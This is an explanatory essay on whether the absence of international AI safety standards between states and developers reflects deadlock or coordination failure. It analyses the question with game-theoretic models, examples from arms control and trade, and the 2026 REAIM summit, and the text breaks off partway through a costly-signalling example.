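# Deadlock or coordination failure: why international agreements on AI safety standards are not reached, and how to tell

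## Two reasons states and developers fail to agree

An AI safety standard is a shared rule on how governments and companies develop, test, report on or release artificial intelligence. States and AI developers have agreed on few binding standards, and two different situations could explain why. In a deadlock, at least one party prefers no agreement to the one on offer. In a coordination failure, every party would gain from some agreement, but they don't reach one. Political scientists used this distinction in the 1980s, mostly to study arms control and trade. They drew on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

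### A testing rule that two powers declined

In February 2026, delegates from 85 states met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The non-binding closing declaration, REAIM (2026), invites states to promote robust testing and evaluation of military AI, write testing requirements into doctrine and procurement, and, where appropriate, certify systems for defined uses. Thirty-five states signed it that day, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*, and the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later grew to 45. The United States and China declined to sign.

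The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves unless their adversaries did the same. This implies that Washington and Beijing would each welcome the restrictions if the other accepted them too. But a government that simply did not want the restrictions would also have declined to accept them.

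The record of earlier summits does not settle which reason applies. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) recounts that the United States and China both endorsed the 2023 text, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 text. The A Coruña declaration is therefore the first in the series that neither has endorsed. An adviser on the process told Reuters that some states were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies, which would fit a government that supports the principle but does not want to be constrained. Relations between the two powers, and between Washington and Europe, had also worsened by then, so a government might still have been willing to accept testing rules, though not in this text or with these partners.

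Whether parties share an interest in a standard depends partly on what it requires. The mildest standards only require parties to tell each other about accidents. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Tests before release, outside inspection and certification demand more, because they take time and expose secrets. The strictest standards would limit the speed of development, replacing racing (developing AI as fast as possible) with pacing (holding development to a speed at which safety measures can keep up). Two parties may share an interest in reporting accidents but none in limiting speed, so a diagnosis of deadlock or coordination failure always applies to a particular standard as well as a particular pair of parties.

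The parties may be governments or developers. Governments can put a rule into law, but only for developers within their jurisdiction. Developers decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it, and they compete with rivals at home as well as abroad. Two states may be deadlocked over a rule that their leading developers would willingly adopt, or the reverse.

### Four outcomes and six games

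Game theorists reduce such a case to two parties who each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. Each can restrain itself (C, for "cooperate") or not (D, for "defect"). Two letters describe an outcome, with one's own move first. In CC both sides restrain themselves, in DD neither does, in DC only the other side does, and in CD only one's own side does.

Whether the parties face deadlock or a coordination failure depends on how each ranks these four outcomes. In the matrices, 4 is the best outcome and 1 the worst, and the row party's rank comes first in each cell. The ranks show only order, so the outcome ranked 4 may be far better than the one ranked 3 or barely better. A choice is dominant if it leaves a party better off whatever the other party does. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no party can gain by changing only its own choice.

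| Harmony | Other restrains itself | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Do not | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

In Harmony, restraint is dominant, since 4 beats 2 and 3 beats 1. A developer whose customers insist on thorough testing might be in this position, because it would test regardless of what its rivals do. Players in Harmony don't need an agreement to reach CC.

| Deadlock | Other restrains itself | Other does not |
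|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Do not | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Other restrains itself | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Do not | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma is named after two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both get lighter sentences if both keep silent than if both inform. A party in this game ranks the outcomes, from best to worst, DC, CC, DD, CD. Deadlock swaps the two middle outcomes, so the order is DC, DD, CC, CD.

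The swap does not change what either side does. If the other side restrains itself, refusing restraint yields 4 in both games, while restraint yields 2 in Deadlock and 3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the other side refuses, refusing yields 3 in Deadlock and 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while restraint yields 1 in both. Refusal is therefore dominant in both games, so both sides refuse, and an observer who watches one round sees mutual refusal (DD) either way. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this is the second-worst outcome for both sides, and mutual restraint would give both their second-best. In Deadlock, mutual refusal is already their second-best outcome, and mutual restraint would make both worse off.

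"Worse off" here means worse by the parties' own rankings of the outcomes. Two governments can therefore be in Deadlock over military AI even if their actions create a danger that every other country would make concessions to remove.

A modest change in beliefs about risk can swap the two middle outcomes, in which both players choose Safe or both choose Unsafe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players repeatedly choose Safe or Unsafe development. In each round a player earns 2.4 for Unsafe play against a Safe rival, 2 if both play Unsafe, 1 if both play Safe, and 0.6 for Safe play against an Unsafe rival. This is the Deadlock order, but Unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. Leaving that risk aside, two players who always play Safe expect 59 points in total for every 68 that two always-Unsafe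 players expect. A risk *p* of losing everything reduces the 68 to 68 × (1 − *p*), which equals 59 when *p* is 9/68, or about 0.132. At any higher risk, two players expect more from always playing Safe than from always playing Unsafe.

Both players would gain from mutual restraint only if the risk is above that threshold. In either case, both are tempted to play unsafe in every round. Two analysts who agree on every payoff but estimate the risk at 10 and 15 per cent would therefore reach opposite diagnoses of the same race.

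| Stag Hunt | Other restrains itself | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Do not | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The Stag Hunt is named after a story by Rousseau in which hunters catch a stag and eat well if they all hold their places, but if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Everyone's first choice is mutual restraint, so no party is tempted to cheat if it expects the others to cooperate. But a party that expects the other side to refuse does better by refusing too (a payoff of 2 rather than 1). Mutual cooperation (CC) and mutual defection (DD) are therefore both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. A developer is in a Stag Hunt if it would gladly delay a release for testing as long as it was sure its rival would too.

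| Chicken | Other restrains itself | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Do not | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. The one who swerves loses face, but a crash is worst for both. In the AI version, each party would like to press on while the other holds back, but considers an unrestrained race by both the worst result, worse even than holding back alone. In each of the two equilibria, exactly one side gives way, so each side has reason to act as if it never would.

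| Battle of the Sexes | Other adopts X | Other adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt X | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Adopt Y | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, each party chooses between two candidate standards, X and Y, and both want a common standard. The row party prefers X and the column party prefers Y, but either would rather adopt the other's favourite than have no common standard. *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, describes the same structure using two friends who want to spend the evening together but like different pubs. The two equilibria, in which both choose the same option, are efficient because no other outcome would be better for both, but the friends may still end up at different pubs.

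Writers on AI often decide in advance which game fits a situation. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship with Chicken, the adoption of safe practices with the Stag Hunt, and standard-setting with the Battle of the Sexes and similar games. In one scenario, a defence minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on autonomous strike drones. The description gives the minister's preferences, including a dislike of the arms race that would follow if both sides pressed on. With a real minister, an analyst would have to establish that preference.

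The ranking itself is also open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) as a Prisoner's Dilemma, noting that only the order of the payoffs matters. It then rejects that order, arguing that racing is not in a country's own interest because it increases various risks and makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, refusal is no longer dominant and the game looks more like a Stag Hunt or even Harmony. The same difficulty arises with other arms races. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, started from a standard family of arms-race models and examined four games that such a rivalry might be: the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, Deadlock and the Stag Hunt.

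### Oye's test and Wagner's warning

A way of sorting these games comes from the political scientist Kenneth Oye. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, asked when states manage to realise mutual interests although no central authority stands above them to enforce their promises. The test has two steps:

1. Does each party prefer CC to DD? If not, there is no mutual benefit to realise, and the game is Deadlock.
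2. Does each party prefer DC to CD? If not, nobody has an incentive to cheat, and self-interest alone leads to the mutual gain. The game is Harmony.

If both answers are yes, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a Stag Hunt or Chicken, the games in which cooperation is, in Oye's words, "desirable but not automatic". The test does not cover the Battle of the Sexes, because its players are not choosing between restraint and refusal.

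The second step is a little too coarse. A party that ranks the outcomes CC, DC, CD, DD answers yes to both steps, but it needs no agreement because restraint is its dominant choice. The exact condition for the second step is that a party either prefers DC to CC, which tempts it to exploit the other side's restraint, or prefers DD to CD, which makes it fear being the only one to hold back. Chicken has only the temptation, the Stag Hunt has only the fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both, which is why Oye expects less cooperation there than in the other two. But the first step is what distinguishes a deadlock from a coordination failure, and it cannot be answered by observing that both sides refuse.

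Oye also advises analysts who see conflict to suspect Deadlock first, and only then ask why the parties missed a mutual interest, much as medical students learn to think of a horse before a zebra when they hear hoofbeats. Oye credits the advice to Harrison Wagner, whose own argument was somewhat different. In *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, Wagner (1983) argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. Wagner called for better models of how parties enforce agreements without a higher authority, which is different from concluding that the parties have nothing to agree on.

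The advice is best taken as a starting assumption. Oye doesn't count how often conflicts turn out to be Deadlocks, and Deadlock is the better first guess only where it is common. The reminder is still useful, because game theorists have written at great length about dilemmas but, as Oye points out, have paid Deadlock little attention because its outcome follows so directly from the preferences. Someone who learns the subject from that literature will naturally think of a dilemma first. "Prisoner's dilemma" was also the phrase used in A Coruña.

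### When one party is enough

One unwilling party is enough to cause a deadlock. If either party prefers mutual defection (DD) to mutual cooperation (CC), there is no joint gain, however much the other would like an agreement. Oye's example is trade between a country that believes in open markets and one that believes in self-sufficiency. It makes no sense to speak of cooperation between them. In the following matrix, the row party has Deadlock preferences and the column party has Stag Hunt preferences.

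| Asymmetric deadlock | Willing party restrains itself | Willing party does not |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling party restrains itself | 2, 4 | 1, 3 |
| Unwilling party does not | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

The unwilling party refuses whatever the other does. The willing party prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, but it expects this refusal and refuses too, because refusing then gives it a payoff of 2 instead of 1. The two refusals look alike from outside, and both parties may even say they cannot hold back while the other side presses ahead. This is the real reason only for the willing party, since the unwilling party would press ahead even if the other side held back.

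Asymmetry matters for AI because the parties are rarely in the same position. One may be ahead in the race, and one may take the dangers more seriously. Such differences can lead a party to want no standard at all. Showing a mutual interest in a rule therefore requires evidence that both Beijing and Washington want it.

Whether two parties are deadlocked also depends on which agreement is on offer. A party that prefers no agreement to a strict testing regime may still prefer a weaker regime to nothing, or accept the strict one in exchange for a concession on trade. A single refusal therefore doesn't show that the parties have no mutual interest, which would require showing that no feasible agreement is better for both than mutual defection (DD).

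### What "coordination failure" means

Economists often use the term more narrowly, to mean getting stuck in one equilibrium when another would be better for everyone. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) traces coordination failures in the economy to situations in which one party's best choice rises with the choices of others. Such situations can have several equilibria. *Coordination Failure*, an entry on Encyclopedia.com, gives an example with the structure of a Stag Hunt. Two players each earn 2 if both choose B and 1 if both choose A, while a player who chooses B alone earns nothing. If both choose A, neither can gain by switching alone, though both would be better off if both chose B.

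In the narrow sense of the term, the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a coordination failure, because it has only one equilibrium and the players have no other to coordinate on. *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985) warned against treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only problem of cooperation, because coordination games have very different properties. Discussions of AI risk use the term more loosely. LessWrong's *Coordination / Cooperation* groups failures to coordinate with failures to cooperate as likely causes of disasters from AI or nuclear war.

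The broad sense of "coordination failure" suits the question of why standards are missing, because it separates deadlock from every case in which the parties have an unrealised mutual interest. It covers three kinds of problem. In cheating problems, modelled by the Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by breaking the agreement. In trust problems, modelled by the Stag Hunt, each side would keep the agreement if it were sure the other would too. In terms disputes, modelled by the Battle of the Sexes, the parties cannot settle on one of several acceptable agreements. Chicken counts as a cheating problem, since each side would rather exploit the other's restraint than match it.

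### The price of a wrong diagnosis

Deadlocks and coordination failures need different remedies. Verification, or checking that the other party is keeping an agreement, helps against cheating, and patient contact between officials helps against mistrust. Neither gives an unwilling party a reason to want the agreement. Breaking a deadlock requires changing the payoffs or how that party sees them, for example through a different offer, a linked concession or new evidence of danger. Someone who mistakes a deadlock for a coordination failure will spend years designing inspections for a treaty that one side does not want, and may urge restraint on the willing side while the other gains a lead. A government that makes the opposite mistake will give up on a standard that both sides would have kept, and race against a rival that would have stopped.

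Such mistakes can last for decades. In May 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union were close to agreement on the main terms of a disarmament treaty, but the talks failed. Scholars later used the episode to test theories about how rivals build cooperation step by step. Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, found from declassified American documents that the United States had not favoured an agreement at the time, so the game had been Deadlock. One of those documents, a memorandum from the secretary of defense to President Eisenhower, became public in full only in July 1989, thirty-four years after the talks.

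## When no shared standard would leave both sides better off

A party prefers no agreement (DD) to mutual restraint (CC) when it expects a standard to do it more harm than good. Suppose a government values avoiding a major AI disaster at 1,000 units and believes that a standard binding both sides would cut the chance of one from 5 to 3 per cent. The standard is then worth 20 units to that government. Against that, it counts 8 for lost growth, 6 for a lead it would give up, 3 for rewriting its own rules and 2 for the anger of domestic groups that would lose out. These drawbacks total 19, so the government prefers the agreement by 1 unit. A small change in any of these numbers would produce a deadlock.

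### Growth, leads and estimates of danger

Restraint delays products, revenue and research, and the delay does the most harm where a government is counting on AI for growth. This concerns poorer countries as well as the leading powers. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, warn that safety requirements could hold back the use of AI to reduce poverty.

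A side that is ahead may refuse an agreement that would erase its lead. Suppose, leaving the danger aside, that the first party to build some advanced system wins a prize worth 100. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of finishing first expects 80 from racing but only 50 from an agreement that evens the chances, so it refuses. A standard that slows both sides equally might preserve the lead, but then the trailing side still expects only 20 and has less reason to sign. Sometimes both sides think they are ahead. If each puts its own chances at 60 per cent, each wants an agreement worth at least 60, and no division of 100 can give both that much. At least one of them is wrong, but until it finds out, it prefers to race.

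Sharing safety work can also reduce a leading state's advantage. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures improve a system's capabilities too, so sharing them may help a rival catch up.

A government may reject a standard because it thinks a disaster is unlikely, or because it takes the danger seriously but doubts that this standard would reduce it. If the government in the opening example expected the standard to lower the risk by one percentage point instead of two, it would value the standard at 10 and refuse. Evidence of danger might persuade a government that thinks AI is safe, but a government that thinks the standard is useless would have to be offered a better one. Such beliefs can spread between countries. Oye cites research by Ernst Haas and colleagues which found that shared ideas about a technology's effects raised the gains that governments expected from cooperating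 on it.

### The cost of changing domestic rules

Governments that want a common rule usually have to change their own laws to get it. The political scientist Daniel Drezner built a theory of global regulation on this adjustment cost and summarised it in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2007). He argues that the governments of the largest markets, then the United States and the European Union, write the rules that others follow, and that effective global rules exist only where those powers agree. Globalisation increases the benefits of agreement but does little to lower the cost of changing existing rules. Drezner expects that cost to be highest in mature sectors such as farming, where people cannot easily leave and so put more effort into politics.

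Genetically modified food is Drezner's example of a deadlock. American and European regulators began with different rules, and farmers, biotechnology firms and consumer groups had strong interests in them. No common rule was better for both governments than keeping their own. Each promoted its own standard abroad, the rest of the world split between the two, and neither government changed the other's preferences. On Internet issues, the two governed effectively together where the benefits were large and the adjustment costs low, but failed to do so where privacy or free speech was involved. In a later post for Cato Unbound, Drezner added that adjustment costs can be so high that not cooperating is best for everyone.

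If this reasoning holds for AI, governments could agree more easily on a format for incident reports than on what chatbots may say about politics. Agreement should also get harder as each country builds its own licensing system and its companies invest in complying with it. But Drezner's evidence comes from two powers with broadly similar economies and political systems. According to a review from the Carnegie Council, having so few great powers makes convergence more likely, and in AI there is a third, China, with very different institutions.

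Different governments of the same country also judge adjustment costs differently, so a deadlock that depends on one government's view might end with an election. In a reply to Drezner in Cato Unbound, Florini proposed climate change as a test of the theory and attributed the American position to "at least the current administration".

A government may even refuse a standard from which its country would gain. Suppose a standard brings a gain of 10 to the public, spread over millions of people, and a loss of 6 to a handful of companies. If officials give the companies' losses double weight, because the companies lobby and the public hardly notices, they count 10 − 12 = −2 and reject the standard. Oye gives the military example of arms suppliers and defence planners, who tend to resist cancelling a weapons system even when the cancellation is a response to a rival's move. Milner (1992), in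 *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*, criticised the game-theoretic literature for neglecting such politics. Milner argued that the literature's hypotheses about states depend on unstated theories about their domestic politics. A matrix that gives "China" or "the United States" a single payoff relies on such a theory.

### When the rival gains more

A state may also turn down a deal that would benefit it because the deal would benefit its rival more. Joseph Grieco made this case in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), against scholars who saw cheating as the main obstacle to cooperation. With no authority above them to protect them, states fear that a partner's larger gain today will become power over them tomorrow. Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

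U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain from the deal, W is its partner's gain, and k, a number above zero, measures how much the state minds the gap between the two. U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for that gap. Suppose a testing standard would bring one state 3 and its partner 5. If k is 1, the standard is worth 3 − 2 = 1 to the first state, which accepts. If k is 2, it is worth 3 − 4 = −1. The state prefers no agreement whenever k is above 1.5, even though it would gain in absolute terms.

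Grieco expected k to be low between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher for a state that is in relative decline or whose partner could easily turn its gains into military strength. By that reasoning, k should be high between Washington and Beijing, especially for AI with military uses. Open University course material illustrates the idea with the same two countries, suggesting that either might give up gains from trade because it is worried about its security relative to the other.

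In the 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco tested the argument on the Tokyo Round trade codes, which were meant to limit non-tariff barriers such as product standards or government purchasing rules that keep out imports. The United States and the European Community spent much of the 1980s trying to make the codes work. Using previously unreported archival material, Grieco concluded that concern about unequal gains explained the record better than the rival theory, which stressed cheating. This is surprising because the two sides were allies, for whom k should have been low. But Grieco found much of the trouble in government purchasing and product standards, where domestic producers also press hard for protection, so the governments may have been protecting those producers rather than guarding against each other. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because nobody can observe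 k separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) presents a model in which states' concern for relative gains changes with the constraints they face, above all with whether a rival could gain from using force. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws on Powell to argue that this concern should be explained rather than assumed. For AI, this means asking what a rival could do with its gains. Better incident reports would give it little to use against anyone, but an inspection that revealed how to train a stronger model might give it a lot.

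The same essay claims more broadly that all gains are relative, because states bargain over divisible goods and a better share for one is a worse share for the other. That is true of a border or a fixed sum of money, but less true of a lower chance of an accident that would harm both sides, because one side can become safer without making the other less safe.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that relative gains matter much less than Grieco supposed once there are more than two competitors. Suppose a state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals, and a deal would give it 3 and its partner 5. If the partner is its only rival, the state ends up at 3 − 5 = −2 and refuses. If there is a second rival that gains nothing, the rivals' average falls to 2.5 and the state comes out ahead by 0.5. With nine rivals, of whom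 only the partner gains, it comes out ahead by about 2.4. Refusing the deal would deny the partner its 5, but the state would also give up a lead of 3 over every other rival.

Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, and that they may shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states dominate. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result about the number of actors did not depend on those assumptions. If Snidal is right, relative gains are a more plausible source of deadlock between the United States and China than among developers, who compete with several rivals at once.

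### Changing the proposal

A deadlock applies only to the agreement on offer, so changing the terms can end it. Suppose A would gain 5 from a standard and B would lose 2. B refuses, and the two are deadlocked. But their combined gain would be 3, so A could compensate B for its loss and still be better off.

| Proposal | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alone | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Standard, and A pays B 3 | +2 | +1 | +3 |
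| Harsher standard alone | +5 | −7 | −2 |
| Harsher standard, and A pays B 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Any payment from A to B between 2 and 5 leaves both better off than no agreement. Instead of paying money, A could lift a trade restriction that is worth 1 to A and reduces B's payoff by 3. A would then end with 4 and B with 1. This is better for A than paying cash, because A loses less by lifting the restriction than B gains.

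A concern for relative gains narrows the range of payments that both sides would accept. If both follow Grieco's formula with k = 1, a payment of 3 leaves B indifferent, because A gains 1 more than B does, which offsets B's own gain of 1. The payment must now fall between 3 and 4. A payment of 3.5 gives each side 1.5, and because there is no gap, both would accept it however large k was. This kind of concern therefore causes a deadlock only if the parties cannot divide the benefits evenly, for instance because no payment would make up for a military advantage.

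In the lower half of the table the total is negative. B now needs more than 7 and A will pay at most 5, so no payment satisfies both. A linked concession could still get the standard adopted, but only by adding a gain that doesn't come from the standard. Suppose the concession costs A 4 and is worth 8 to B. Each side then gains 1 from the package. But both would do better to drop the standard, keep the concession and have B pay A 6 for it, which would leave each with 2.

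### When the public would gain and the parties would not

These totals include only the negotiating parties. Blomquist and colleagues describe AI safety as a public good: nobody can be excluded from its benefits, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. Developers pay for safety measures but receive only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety.

Suppose complying with a standard costs a developer 2. Each developer that complies makes accidents rarer, which is worth 0.5 to every developer in the agreement and 15 to the public. If two developers both comply, each gets 2 × 0.5 − 2 = −1, while the public gets 30. The developers are deadlocked because both are better off without the standard, even though it would bring society as a whole a net gain of 28. More trust between them would not change this, but the government could require compliance by law, make developers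 liable for the harm they cause, or pay each of them more than 1 to comply.

Whether there is a deadlock also depends on how many developers are in the agreement. If five comply, each gets 5 × 0.5 − 2 = 0.5, so they now have a mutual interest. But any one of them could save 2 by not complying and would lose only 0.5, so the deadlock has become a cheating problem. Blomquist and colleagues call this free-riding, and it is easy to confuse with deadlock because companies spend too little on safety in both cases. Unlike deadlocked developers, who would lobby against a rule that bound everyone, free-riders would welcome it.

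### What can create the missing interest

New evidence of danger can lead a party to value restraint more. Oye describes "instructional" strategies, in which one government tries to change another's understanding of cause and effect. In the SALT I arms talks, for example, American negotiators tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side could win a nuclear war because each could destroy the other. International bodies can also gather information that changes how states see their interests. But a rival has a motive to exaggerate the danger. The leader in AI knows that a government that is behind has good reason to describe the technology as too dangerous to pursue.

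Drezner recounts that after the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the European Union both wanted stricter financial regulation and created common standards, although their own financial sectors were unhappy about it. But the costs of adjustment were heaviest in developing countries, which had less say. A pause in AI development would impose large costs on the leading powers, so it might take a much worse shock to make them agree to one. The shock could also come too late, since a safety standard is meant to prevent the kind of disaster that would show it was needed.

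Side payments work whenever the total gain is positive, as in the example of A and B. But B knows its own losses better than A does, so if it would lose 2, it can claim it would lose 4 and hold out for more. Other parties that would have signed for nothing may also start asking for payment. Money or technology given to a rival may strengthen it, which brings back the problem of relative gains.

Linking a standard to another issue avoids some of these drawbacks. Drezner notes that when activists won a public health exception to international patent rules in 2001, the United States responded with bilateral trade deals that included stricter patent terms. The other governments accepted these terms to gain access to the American market. This pressure depends on one side being larger, however, and neither the United States nor the European Union managed to change the other's position on genetically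 modified crops. Linkage also makes the standard vulnerable to disputes over the other issue. If a government accepts testing rules in return for access to chips, a later dispute over chips may end the testing.

Threats give states a reason to agree by making the alternative worse. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a deterrent of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). If one state tried to dominate AI unilaterally, its rivals would sabotage the project, with measures ranging from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argued that the great powers were already in something like it.

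Suppose a leader values racing at 8 if it isn't sabotaged and −2 if it is, and values an agreement at 5. If it puts the chance of sabotage at q, racing is worth 8(1 − q) − 2q, or 8 − 10q, so it prefers the agreement when q exceeds 0.3. The agreement is still worth only 5 to the leader, which would prefer racing again if q fell below 0.3.

The main objection is that rivals may not detect the bid for dominance in time. Unlike a missile test, a decisive improvement in an algorithm may not be visible from space. Rivals that wait for clear proof may strike too late to stop the project, but acting on a mistaken suspicion may start a war between nuclear powers. A leader that doubts they would take that risk will put q below 0.3 and continue to race, with a new reason to hide its work.

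## When both sides would gain but no agreement follows

Cheating problems, trust problems and disputes over terms have different remedies. For AI, several of these remedies depend on how much one side can learn about the other's computers.

### Cheating and the time it takes to notice

Suppose two developers promise not to train larger models until they have finished testing their current ones. Each quarter, a developer earns 6 if both keep the promise (the reward, R), 10 if it alone cheats (the temptation, T), 2 if both cheat (the punishment, P) and 0 if only its rival cheats (the sucker's payoff, S). *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, uses these standard letters. Since T > R > P > S, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both developers would cheat if they faced this choice only once.

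If two developers expect to deal with each other for years, cheating today puts later cooperation at risk. In the simplest arrangement, which game theorists call grim trigger, each developer restrains itself until it sees a breach, then never again. How strongly this threat deters cheating depends on the discount factor δ, the value today of a payoff of 1 next quarter. The discount factor is low if a developer is impatient or thinks the relationship may soon end.

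A developer that always keeps the promise earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A developer that cheats earns T at once and P in every later quarter, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping the promise pays at least as well when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 4/8, or 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.8, a developer expects 30 from keeping the promise and 18 from cheating. At 0.4, the developer expects 10 from keeping the promise and about 11.3 from cheating, so it would break the promise.

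This assumes that the rival notices a breach within one quarter. If detection takes *n* quarters, the cheater collects T for *n* quarters before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

| Detection lag | Lowest quarterly discount factor at which the promise holds |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.50 |
| 6 months | 0.71 |
| 1 year | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 0.92 |

AI makes this condition hard to meet. Suppose each developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance every quarter that someone will win the race permanently, after which the promise is worth nothing. Even a perfectly patient developer has a quarterly discount factor of only 0.8. The promise holds with a lag of nine months (0.8³ is about 0.51) but not with a lag of a year (0.8⁴ is about 0.41). In a real race, cheating may also bring the end closer, which would shorten the tolerable lag further.

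The obvious remedy is faster detection. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) that inspectors need to catch a forbidden training run while it is still going on. If they discover it only after someone has finished and copied the model, they provide information too late for it to serve as a warning.

Another remedy is to reduce what a cheater can gain before discovery, for instance by limiting how many chips each side may hold in one place. If that lowers T from 10 to 8, the right-hand side of the condition falls to one third, and at a discount factor of 0.8 the promise still holds with a lag of a full year.

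### When neither side is sure of the other

How sure of its rival a developer must be before it restrains itself depends on the payoffs. Suppose a developer values a joint delay for testing at 10, releasing early while its rival delays at 7, a race in which neither delays at 4, and delaying alone at −2. This is a Stag Hunt. If the developer thinks its rival will delay with probability *p*, then delaying is worth 10*p* − 2(1 − *p*) and not delaying is worth 7*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Delaying pays when 3*p* ≥ 6(1 − *p*), so *p* must be at least 2/3. In general,

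*p* ≥ (P − S)/[(P − S) + (R − T)]

The numerator is the loss from being the only one to hold back, and R − T is what a party gains by matching the other's restraint instead of taking advantage of it. If customers or a government covered part of the cost of delaying alone, so that S rose from −2 to 1, the threshold would fall to 1/2. This kind of insurance can make a standard workable even if neither party becomes more confident that the other will hold back.

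Two developers that both want a joint delay can still fail to achieve one, because each has to guess what the other expects. Suppose one developer is 80 per cent sure that its rival wants a joint delay, and thinks such a rival would risk going first 80 per cent of the time. It then puts *p* at 0.64, just under the threshold, and releases early. Its rival may make the same calculation and release early too.

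The same difficulty arises when the Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated. In the earlier example of the promise about larger models, now with a discount factor of 0.6, each developer chooses between grim trigger and never restraining itself. The table shows one developer's total payoffs.

| | Rival restrains itself until it sees a breach | Rival never restrains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain until a breach | 15 | 3 |
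| Never restrain | 13 | 5 |

The payoffs are now ordered as in a Stag Hunt, and restraint is the better choice only if the rival is at least 50 per cent likely to start by cooperating. At a discount factor of 0.8, the threshold drops to 1/7, or about 14 per cent. A long future therefore makes the promise enforceable and also reduces the confidence each side needs to make it.

People in experiments behave roughly this way. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 studies in which 2,415 participants played Prisoner's Dilemmas that continued after each round with a fixed probability. They then estimated behaviour in a game where the condition for cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least one third. About half of experienced players cooperated in the first round when the probability was 0.5, and about 81 per cent did when it was 0.895. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible,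 but many people cooperate only when the probability is well above the minimum.

### How a costly act can build trust

Promises alone do little to raise *p*, because a rival that meant to cheat would make the same promises. Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) proposes using costly signals, which are acts that a side with bad intentions would lose too much by imitating. Such signals can reassure when trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applied the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, whose withdrawals from Afghanistan and eastern Europe gave up what an expansionist government would have wanted to keep.

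The mechanism works in two rounds, a small one that tests intentions and a large one with higher stakes. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate it with payoffs for two types of player. In the large round, a trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from exploiting the other side. An exploiter gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from exploiting. Either type gets 0 if neither side shows restraint and −1 if it alone does. In the small round, all these payoffs are multiplied by a fraction α.

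Suppose each side initially thinks the other is only 10 per cent likely to be trustworthy, and expects trustworthy players to restrain themselves in the small round and exploiters to refuse.

- An exploiter that refuses in the small round expects 0.2α and gets nothing later, because it has given itself away. If it fakes restraint, it expects to lose 0.8α in the small round and to gain 0.2 by betraying a trusting partner in the large one. Faking doesn't pay if α is at least 0.2.
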